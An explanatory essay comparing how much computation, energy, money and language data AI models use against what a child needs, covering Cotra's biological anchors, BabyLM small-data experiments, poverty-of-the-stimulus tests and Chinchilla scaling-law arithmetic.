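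The highest guess is the evolution anchor, which covers the computation done by every nervous system that has ever existed. If about 10^21 small animals are alive at any time, and each has a nervous system that performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. Nearly all of it happens in tiny worms, because they are so numerous. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft essay on the criticisms of this anchor, uses 10^41. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the whole forecast, gives 10^45, but the arithmetic fits the lower figure.

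Cotra gave the most weight to guesses in between. For these she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She used machine-learning experiments to estimate how many training examples such a network would need, and multiplied that number by the length of each example. That length, which she called the horizon, is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A model that gets feedback after an hour needs 3,600 times as much computation per example as one that gets feedback after a second.

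To turn the anchors into dates, Cotra combined them into one weighted range of computation requirements. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would lower the requirements, and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the computation a developer could afford. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted range affordable by then. Her median estimate was the early 2050s.

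By 2022, developers had trained models with more computation than the raw lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, but none of those models could do everything an educated adult can. Grok 4's training used 500 times that amount. This suggests either that the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP per second, or that current training gets less out of each operation than a brain does. Some of the extra computation also gives models a breadth that no person has.

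Cotra estimated that machines would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Applying that penalty to 10^24 FLOP gives about 3 × 10^26, which Grok 4's training run slightly exceeded. The upper end is 3 × 10^27, which the largest runs of 2026 may be approaching. Current models are a poor test of the corrected anchor because the correction itself is shaky. According to *Open Thread 422*, a reader named David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that it rested on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have produced much the same penalty 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning.

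Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, and with seeing that more computation would drive most of the progress. He says her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Along with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, while he puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

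The mistake came mostly from Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She relied on a study of image-recognition programs which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on that goal directly. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

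When John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this agrees with what many people in the field now expect. That agreement is weak confirmation and doesn't show that the anchors were right. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

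Some critics objected to the method as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations irrelevant. As of February 2026 Alexander saw no such change, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s. Jennifer Lin, in a prize-winning review, questioned whether the architectures of 2022 could scale to general intelligence. She also doubted that evolution sets an upper limit on the computation required. A search as long as evolution's can find a general intelligence only if the space of programs being searched contains one, and nobody knows how to specify such a space that is also practical to search.

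The error about algorithms also matters when comparing a model with a child. If efficiency triples every year, one FLOP in 2025 does as much as 243 FLOP did in 2020. The ratio of 800 therefore applies only to the methods in use at the time, and a developer could have trained an equally good model with less computation a year later.

### Energy, and Altman's comparison

On 20 February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about AI's use of electricity. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He said training a person takes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, on top of the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy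 a person uses to answer one question. He thinks a fair comparison would be between the energy each uses to answer a question after training, and that AI has "probably" caught up by that measure.

A body that uses 100 watts on average, or about 2,070 kilocalories of food a day, uses 17.5 MWh in 20 years. The 100-watt figure is somewhat high for a small child. The brain uses 20 of the 100 watts, or 3.5 MWh over the 20 years.

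Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310,000 MWh. It started with the 700 watts that an H100 can draw, doubled that to cover the other equipment in the servers, and added a fifth for cooling and power conversion. It then took off a quarter, because chips seldom run at full power during training, and multiplied the result by 246 million chip-hours. The total is as much energy as 17,700 people get from food between birth and age 20.

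The training run used 89,000 times as much energy as the brain alone. By Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the run performed 800 times as many operations and used about 110 times as much energy on each. The factor of 110 comes from the chips and their cooling. Hardware as energy-efficient as the brain would eliminate it without making the model more sample-efficient.

How the run compares with one person also depends on how many people share it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. Grok has far fewer, but if a run of Grok 4's size served a billion people, each user's share would be 0.31 kWh, about what a body uses in three hours. With 10 million users, each share would be 31 kWh, or 13 days of food. With 17,700 users, it would be 17.5 MWh, the energy in the food one person eats while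 growing up. However, a user who asks for a few recipes gets far less than the benefit of a trained adult.

Altman has a reasonable case on single answers. In 2025 he said a ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A person running at 100 watts uses 0.6 watt-hours in 22 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the message. AI agents that work through long tasks use much more energy.

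The energy comparison is flawed because a child's energy use, unlike a training cluster's, is mostly not for learning. Nearly all of the 17.5 MWh, used at 100 watts, keeps the child alive and would be needed even if the child learned nothing, whereas people run a training cluster only to produce a model. Some critics called it dehumanising to reduce childhood to its energy inputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, the chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings.

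Another objection, which favours Altman, is that food energy leaves out the fuel that farms, factories, lorries and kitchens use to get the food to the table. In rich countries this fuel is often estimated at around ten times the energy in the food itself, which would raise the total to about 175 MWh. Americans each use about 81 MWh a year for all purposes, so by that measure an average upbringing takes about 1,600 MWh, and Grok 4's training run used as much energy as only 190 upbringings. But the 81 MWh counts fuel, while the figure for Grok 4 counts electricity. If xAI's gas turbines turned 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, the run used as much energy as about 480 upbringings. Neither comparison includes the energy needed to manufacture the chips.

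Altman's appeal to evolution does not work. Tom's Hardware points out that AI has the same ancestry, since people designed the computers. People also wrote the text that the models train on. If an estimate for a child includes the lives of 100 billion ancestors, the estimate for a model has to include them too, plus the resources used in training.

### Money

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015, up to age 17. That is about $320,000 in 2025 prices. Low-income families spend about a quarter less, and high-income families about 60% more. Public schools spend roughly $17,000 per pupil each year, which adds $221,000 over 13 years and brings the total, excluding university, to about $540,000.

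Much of this money pays for housing and food. Counting only schools and what families spend on childcare and education leaves about $270,000. Neither total includes the parents' own time. Two hours of undivided attention a day for 18 years, valued at $20 an hour, would add another $260,000.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million. It got the same figure by pricing the chips at a rental rate of about $2 an hour and by adding the wear on purchased chips to the price of electricity. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of the total at the prices assumed. The final run cost as much as raising and schooling about 900 American children.

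But developers spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. If Grok 4's final run was a similar share of xAI's spending, the computing behind it cost $2.2 billion to $5.1 billion, the same as 4,000 to 9,400 childhoods. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error margins.

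It is hard to say whether to count the experiments. They produce methods that a developer can reuse for the next model, so they are more like discovering how to teach than teaching one pupil, and the cost of a child's schooling does not include the cost of developing teaching methods. But a company that wants to build a frontier model without copying someone else's methods has to run the experiments.

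Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final run had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. For a few models they examined in detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost. Adding staff in that proportion to Grok 4's final run would raise its cost to between $690 million and $960 million.

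Developers rarely say what they pay for data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for running its models. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else. Legal claims can add to the cost of data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, three times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books.

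Costs have risen steeply since then. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers. If research still takes 60% of Anthropic's computing budget, as it did in 2025, and final runs take the same share of research as at the three other companies, then Anthropic is spending $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion a year on final runs. The low end would pay to raise and school more than 4,000 children, though that spending may cover several models.

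## Experiments that train language models on a child's share of words

To compare language models with children on equal amounts of language, researchers can train a new model on about as many words as a child hears, then test it on things that children know. The model's weights start out random, so whatever it learns has to come from the small corpus and the training method. If the model does as well as a child, current methods need no more language than people do, at least for the skills tested. If it does worse, the child must have some advantage other than the number of words heard.

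Models trained on trillions of tokens are little use for this purpose. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, note that such a model may have been trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears. Its corpus may even include linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences. A small model still has an advantage over a baby, because its text is already divided into words, while speech is a continuous stream of sound. Wilcox and colleagues think this matters little for learning grammar.

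### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM competition, which limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words, has run every year since 2023. Entrants may use the organisers' corpus or assemble their own. The organisers' 100-million-word corpus for 2025 contained 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the simplified English Wikipedia and 9 million from other dialogue (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

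The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of which objects are in which box, and understanding short passages. In 2025 the organisers added a score for human likeness, which measures, for example, whether people read more slowly at words the model gives a low probability, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

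The models need extra training on each of the passage tasks. The organisers looked into giving instructions and examples in a prompt instead, but found that models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from prompts. Earlier research suggests that the mechanisms for this kind of learning, called in-context learning, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times the larger word limit. Large models look most like quick human learners when they learn in context, but they seem to need far more text than a child receives before they can do it.

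The table gives the main results for 2025. The baselines were GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, and the older GPT-2.

| Model | Words in corpus | Language tests | Human likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| Simple Diffusion, winner on language tests | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| CLASS-IT, winner on human likeness | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
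| GPT-2 | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, winner on language tests | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 | 33.3 |
| MoEP, winner on human likeness | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 10 million | 56.1 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 | 34.5 |

No new entry trained on 100 million words beat the previous year's winner, though some trained on 10 million did. AMLM-Hard-Decay scored higher on the language tests with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so at that level of skill, a better training method more than made up for having a tenth of the data. This supports the view that developers could close some of the gap if they had more reason to use less text.

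On BLiMP alone, GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). Individual adults score a little under 90%. When the researchers who built the test combined the judgments of 20 people, the score rose to 96%.

As of early December 2026, the organisers do not seem to have published overall results for the 2026 round, but individual entries give some idea of them. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports an entry that, when submitted, ranked first in a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, 11 points above its baseline. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a model trained only on French, within the 100-million-word limit, that scored 86% on a Quebec French counterpart of BLiMP. The tests differ, so the score isn't directly comparable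 with the English ones, but it suggests that English is not a special case.

The word limits count the words in text generated by a language model, but not those in the far larger corpus used to train that model. Edman and Fraser used a large language model to summarise and translate their training text, and a third of GPT-BERT's corpus in 2024 was Cosmopedia, a collection written by another model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the kind of data the experiment is supposed to exclude.

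### What helped and what did not

The best results have come from changing the architecture or the training objective, which is the task the model is trained to do. GPT-2 only predicts the next token from the ones before it. GPT-BERT also fills in gaps using the words on both sides, so it presumably learns more from each sentence. AMLM-Hard-Decay fills in gaps too, and hides the words it predicts poorly more often than those it predicts well. Bazin and colleagues object that filling in gaps is a poor model of a child, who has to produce sentences from beginning to end. In their review, the best model that only predicts the next word scored 75% on BLiMP with 100 million words of training text.

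In all three rounds up to 2025, many entrants ordered the text from simple to complex, as if for a growing child. This has not helped consistently, whether they measured complexity by sentence length, range of vocabulary or grammatical structure. Orderings based on the model's state during training have done better, but parents could not order what a child hears in this way.

Adding images has not helped either. In 2024 and 2025, none of the entries trained on pictures with captions beat the organisers' baselines. The only such entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 on the text tests, against 31.1 for the better baseline. This is weak evidence about the value of sight, because the organisers supplied images in a processed form that they suspect held entrants back, and a captioned photograph is very different from what a toddler sees while someone is talking. Entrants could also have a larger model correct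 or grade the small one's writing, but no such entry beat the best models trained on text alone. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) say they dropped the separate tracks for both approaches partly for these reasons.

Training models on speech addressed to children has had mixed effects. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. If child-directed speech were especially good for learning grammar, whatever the learner, the model trained on it should have scored higher. Frank's suggestion that children benefit from the kind of language they hear could still be right if the benefit depends on things a transcript leaves out.

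### Ten passes over the same text

A model may be trained on its corpus several times, while a child hears most sentences once. The first two rounds of BabyLM did not limit repetition, and in 2024 models trained for more passes tended to score higher. Since 2025, entrants may train a model on at most 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one, counting repeats. For most entries that means a limit of ten passes. GPT-BERT and Simple Diffusion both used all ten in 2025. At the rate measured in the Denver recordings, a child would need more than 200 years to hear a billion words.

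The organisers first justified unlimited repetition by saying that people can keep learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that children learn grammar this way. The larger track's text contains as many words as a child has heard by about age 13, but with repetition the model processes ten times that number.

On a fair count, though, the model uses far less computation than a child. The larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which takes roughly 10^18 FLOP at the usual six operations per weight per token. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain gives about 4 × 10^23 FLOP over 13 years, several hundred thousand times more. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, but a child can clearly do far more computation on each sentence than these models do in ten readings.

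### Grammar that children rarely hear evidence for

BLiMP mostly tests rules for which ordinary speech provides plenty of examples. Linguists who believe in inborn grammar rely on rarer cases. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might instead move the first auxiliary verb and get "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Children seldom hear a sentence that would rule this out, yet they learn the correct rule. Noam Chomsky argues from this "poverty of the stimulus" that children must start with some knowledge of what grammars can be like.

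Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested models on question formation and three other rules that linguists use in this argument:

- In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to mean the girl, so "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong. Linguists call this pronoun binding.
- Question words cannot ask about certain parts of a sentence, which linguists call islands. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is grammatical, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not.
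- "Want to" sometimes becomes "wanna", as in "When do you wanna laugh?", but "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They built corpora of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They also made versions of these without sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. They trained transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models), older neural networks called LSTMs, and simple programs that only count sequences of up to five words. The test had 500 sentence pairs for each of nine variants of the rules.

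The table shows the transformers' scores beside results that Yang and colleagues took from earlier studies of children. The 10-million-word models had no direct examples of the rules. The GPT-2 in the table is OpenAI's original model, trained on roughly 70 times as much text as the largest of these corpora.

| Rule | 10 million words | 100 million words | Original GPT-2 | Younger children | Older children |
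|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun binding | 53% | 73% | 78% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Question formation | 56% | 52% | 79% | 38% (age 3 to 4½) | 80% (age 4½ to 6) |
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 95% | 55–67% (age 3 to 4) | 78–93% (age 4 to 5) |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 92% | 44% | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |

With 10 million words, the transformers beat chance on all four rules. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a learner can pick up something about these rules from indirect evidence. The result is statistically sound, but 53% on binding falls far short of knowing the rule. The "wanna" result is even less impressive, because the program that counts word sequences, which has no other knowledge of grammar, scored 77% on the same corpus. That program also did better than the transformer on questions, with 61%.

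The models differ most clearly from children on binding. A six-year-old, who has heard about 28 million words at the Denver rate, gets nearly 90% right, while transformers trained on 30 million words scored 58%. The transformers improved from about 65% at 50 million words to 73% at 100 million, and were still improving there, although Yang and colleagues say that the models level off at about 75% even with 100 million words. The original GPT-2 is better evidence for a plateau, because it was trained on far more text and reached only 78%. On questions, the transformers stayed near chance with every amount of training text up to 100 million words, so more text of this kind would probably not have helped much.

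The results depended on the kind of text. With 100 million words, models trained on the child-oriented mix beat models trained on Wikipedia by 73% to 61% on binding and by 92% to 66% on "wanna", a word that rarely appears in an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia models did better on questions, by 60% to 52%.

Yang and colleagues also built in some preferences that children might be born with. They gave one model early practice on nested brackets and guided another with the grammatical structure of each sentence. A third began with a short memory that lengthened during training. These changes helped on broad grammar tests, but the gains on the four rules were smaller and less consistent. The model guided by grammatical structure did better on questions and binding, but not on islands.

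The comparison with children is only approximate, because the children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models only had to assign probabilities to two written sentences. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, scored over 90% on all nine variants, so a network can learn the rules. Nobody knows how little text it would need with better methods. Yang and colleagues used the GPT-2 design for their transformers, and GPT-BERT, which does much better on BLiMP, might have done better here too.

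### Training on what particular children heard

BabyLM's corpus is a mixture that no actual child has heard, but other experiments use recordings from real homes. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published the best known of these in *Science* in 2024. They used video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of usable video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The researchers trained a network to match each utterance with what the camera recorded at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four images, the network picked the right image about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

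This experiment shows that a learner with no inborn vocabulary can connect some words to objects using a small part of one child's experience. The main test covered only 22 words and used images from the same child's video. On photographs of other objects against plain backgrounds, accuracy fell to about 35%. The experiment did not test grammar.

Researchers at the same university later trained text models on transcripts from three children, but the recordings came from very different studies, which made it hard to say why the models differed. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used BabyView, which contains about 1,500 hours of head-camera video from children aged six months to three years. They trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and further models on combinations of families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens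 and totaled 2.8 million.

Models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55% to 58% on a grammar test with simple vocabulary, and models trained on all 20 families' transcripts reached 63% to 67%. Scores on world knowledge stayed at chance however many families the researchers added. The models also failed to infer that what is true of a category is true of its members, such as that a new kind of bird probably has feathers.

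These scores are weak evidence of what a child could learn from a full childhood of such speech, because the corpora are small. Even if every token were a whole word, the average family's transcript would equal about 11 days of adult speech at the Denver rate, and all 20 together just over seven months. *Baby Scale* is more useful for comparing families. Some transcripts produced noticeably better models than others of similar length, and the difference was related to how varied the sentences were and how much the child and adults responded to each other. Developmental psychologists have found that similar features help children. But Feng and colleagues found that the models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learn particular words no better than word frequency did.

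### The dispute over inborn grammar

Some researchers say that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because they learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the small-data experiments don't support this. The models fall short of human scores even on ordinary grammar, and they do much worse on the rules the argument is about. In the first round of BabyLM, most entries also tended to generalise from surface features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", when they could have used a grammatical feature, such as the form of the main verb. But these models' failure doesn't show that inborn grammar is necessary, since other learners without it might succeed.

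Bazin and colleagues interpret much the same results differently from Yang and colleagues because the two groups set different standards. Yang and colleagues ask whether a model does better than chance without direct examples of a rule, which would show that ordinary speech carries some information about it. That is enough to answer a linguist who says that nothing in the input could guide a learner to the rule. Bazin and colleagues ask whether the model does as well as a person. Explaining how children learn requires a model that meets this standard, and no model trained on a child's share of words has done so consistently.

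In December 2025 a group of linguists and a neurobiologist rejected the whole approach in *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025). They were responding to an article in which the language scientists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that linguists can learn from language models. Bolhuis and colleagues object that models need vast amounts of data, while children can build grammatical structures without hearing relevant examples. They add that children go through stages in which they consistently use constructions that no adult around them uses, and that nothing similar happens in a model's training. Their other main objection is that models can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on counting positions in a sentence, about as easily as real ones. They cite experiments in which models learned backward English as well as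 normal English.

The point about vast data applies to commercial models but not to BabyLM, where the better argument for Bolhuis and colleagues is that the models still don't match children. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, dispute the point about impossible languages. They cite an experiment Mahowald worked on, in which every impossible version of English was harder for models than the real language. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If people can learn such languages too, a model's ability to learn them doesn't prove that it is unlike a person. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study because it also found that impossible rules did not engage the brain's language areas in the usual way.

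Futrell and Mahowald think language models count against one kind of inborn knowledge, a strict set of rules that applies only to language, but they do not claim that children start with nothing. Children could instead start with many mild preferences, some of them useful for other kinds of learning as well. That fits the small-data results fairly well. Current models learn some grammar without a strict set of rules built in, so such rules may not be needed, but the models learn more slowly than children, which suggests that children have some helpful preferences that the models lack. Such preferences would also fit easily into the genome. Nobody has yet built a model with the right preferences, so this remains a guess.

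### Grammar is a small part of what a child learns

A good score on BLiMP is weak evidence of a model's general ability. Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM models do about as well on it as a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which can hold a conversation and write computer code. On the tests of understanding, the small models are still behind both Llama and people. Charpentier and colleagues also describe an experiment on the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying neither too much nor too little, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. So even if a small model matched adults on grammar, that would not show that 100 million words are enough for the rest of what a 13-year-old can do.

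A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the models receive only a written record of what children experience. The record leaves out tone of voice and what people are pointing at, and most of the models cannot say something and see how somebody reacts. From a transcript, a model might get only the six words "No, put that one in there." A child who hears them with a toy in each hand and an open box on the floor can work out what they mean, and learn a little more about what "in" means.

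## Whether computation can replace data: scaling laws and fixed-data experiments

Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters are small and do far less computation than a brain. A much larger network, or much more computation on each sentence, might make up for some of the missing text. This matters to AI developers because the computation they use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*).

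### How much data an infinitely large network would save

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

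*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. Its constants differ from the original ones because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early.

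| | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Suppose a developer has trained a compute-optimal model, meaning one that divides its computation between size and data so as to get the lowest possible loss. An infinitely large network could reach the same loss with less data, and a short derivation shows how much less:

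1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so on a fixed budget a network that is 1% larger gets 1% less data.
2. Making the network 1% larger cuts the size penalty by *a* percent, and taking away 1% of the data raises the data penalty by *b* percent. At the best split these changes cancel out, so *a* times the size penalty equals *b* times the data penalty.
3. The two penalties together are therefore (1 + *b*/*a*) times the data penalty.
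4. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so its data penalty can be (1 + *b*/*a*) times as large before its loss is any worse.
5. The data penalty shrinks in proportion to *D*^*b*, so the infinite network needs (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*) times less data.

That factor is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refit. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds it to 10 and uses it to argue against a popular explanation of human efficiency, that the brain is larger than current models. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Because larger models need less data, some people expect models to catch up once they are one or two orders of magnitude larger. By the refit, a model with 100 trillion weights would need 21 trillion tokens to match one with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens,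 and even an infinitely large model would need 12 trillion. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

Errors in the constants are probably too small to make the explanation work. Moving both exponents by one standard error still gives a factor between 6 and 8 in the refit. For an infinitely large network to reduce the data needed by a factor of 100,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.06, a sixth of their measured values.

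### Why the saving is larger for small models

Patel's calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, which by the refit has about 20 training tokens per weight. Many commercial models have far more. A small network costs less to run, so a developer who expects many users may choose one and train it on more text to make up for its size. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per weight. Such a model has a large size penalty, so replacing it with an infinitely large network would save much more data than replacing a compute-optimal one. The table compares models trained with the same amount of computation.

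| Tokens per weight | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, refit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| 50 times the optimal ratio | 113 times | 93 times |
| 100 times the optimal ratio | 202 times | 163 times |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of very different sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each. Under the refit, an infinitely large network could match the model with 8 billion weights after 90 billion tokens and the one with 405 billion weights after 1.4 trillion. At the 2,000 words an hour that Patel assumes, a young adult has received about 260 million tokens of language. Each Llama model received 58,000 times as much, but the infinitely large network would need only about 350 times as much to match the small model and 5,000 times as much to match the large one. The original constants roughly double these last two ratios. Much of the gap between a person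 and a small, heavily trained model therefore comes from a commercial decision to save on running costs, though this is less true of the largest models.

### What the formula leaves out

A scaling law compares models at equal loss, and people are poor at predicting the next token. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to be better at it than people, although people do much better on most other tests. No amount of reading would bring a person down to a modern model's loss, so the ratio of the data each needs to reach the same loss is undefined. Patel compares a saving measured in loss with a human advantage measured in general competence. Loss and competence needn't change at the same rate, so his argument is strong evidence about how larger networks would affect loss, but weaker evidence about how they would affect competence.

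The formula is also unreliable far outside the range of the original experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results, including the Chinchilla data, and searched for other constants that fitted them at least as well as the ones the standard procedure finds. They then used each set of constants to predict results at 300 times the computation of the largest run. The predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some researchers raise the sum of the two penalties to a further power. The extra power cancels out at equal loss, so it wouldn't change the form of the derivation, but it would change the fitted exponents.

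A child is much further outside the range, with 260 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses, or one token for every 385,000 synapses. The formula already fitted badly for five models in the Chinchilla data that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit. Those models did worse than the formula predicted, whereas the brain-size explanation would be supported only if they had done better.

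*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that the formula also treats every training token as new. A developer who is short of text can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that, in experiments from 2023, up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

### The brain as a very large network

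Defenders of the brain-size explanation reply that animals and AI developers faced different shortages. An animal can gather only so much experience in one lifetime, but it can grow more synapses if it finds enough food. Developers long had plenty of text and too few chips. It would therefore make sense for evolution to produce huge networks that learn from little data, even though a developer with a fixed computing budget would consider that design wasteful.

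This might explain some of the gap in driving. The computer in recent Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. A human driver has about 3,000 times that many synapses. If a small network has to make up for its size with data, it could need far more miles of driving than a person, even if its way of learning is equally good.

For language, the formula barely supports the explanation. With only 260 million tokens, nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the data penalty, so going from a trillion weights to 100 trillion would reduce the two penalties combined by only about 1.5%. The brain's size may help it see, move and remember, but its advantage in learning language from so few words must come from something the formula doesn't describe.

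In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern says he thinks current models stop too early at memorising their training text, which leaves them with many useful shortcuts but a poor grasp of the underlying rules. He points to grokking, which researchers have observed in small networks that learn arithmetic. The network first memorises the answers to its practice problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, with steady pressure to keep the weights small, the network sometimes learns a general method that solves new problems too. Gwern suspects that a vastly oversized network could do something similar with language. He would train one with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. He would repeatedly raise and lower the size of the training steps so that the network kept moving away from the solutions it had memorised.

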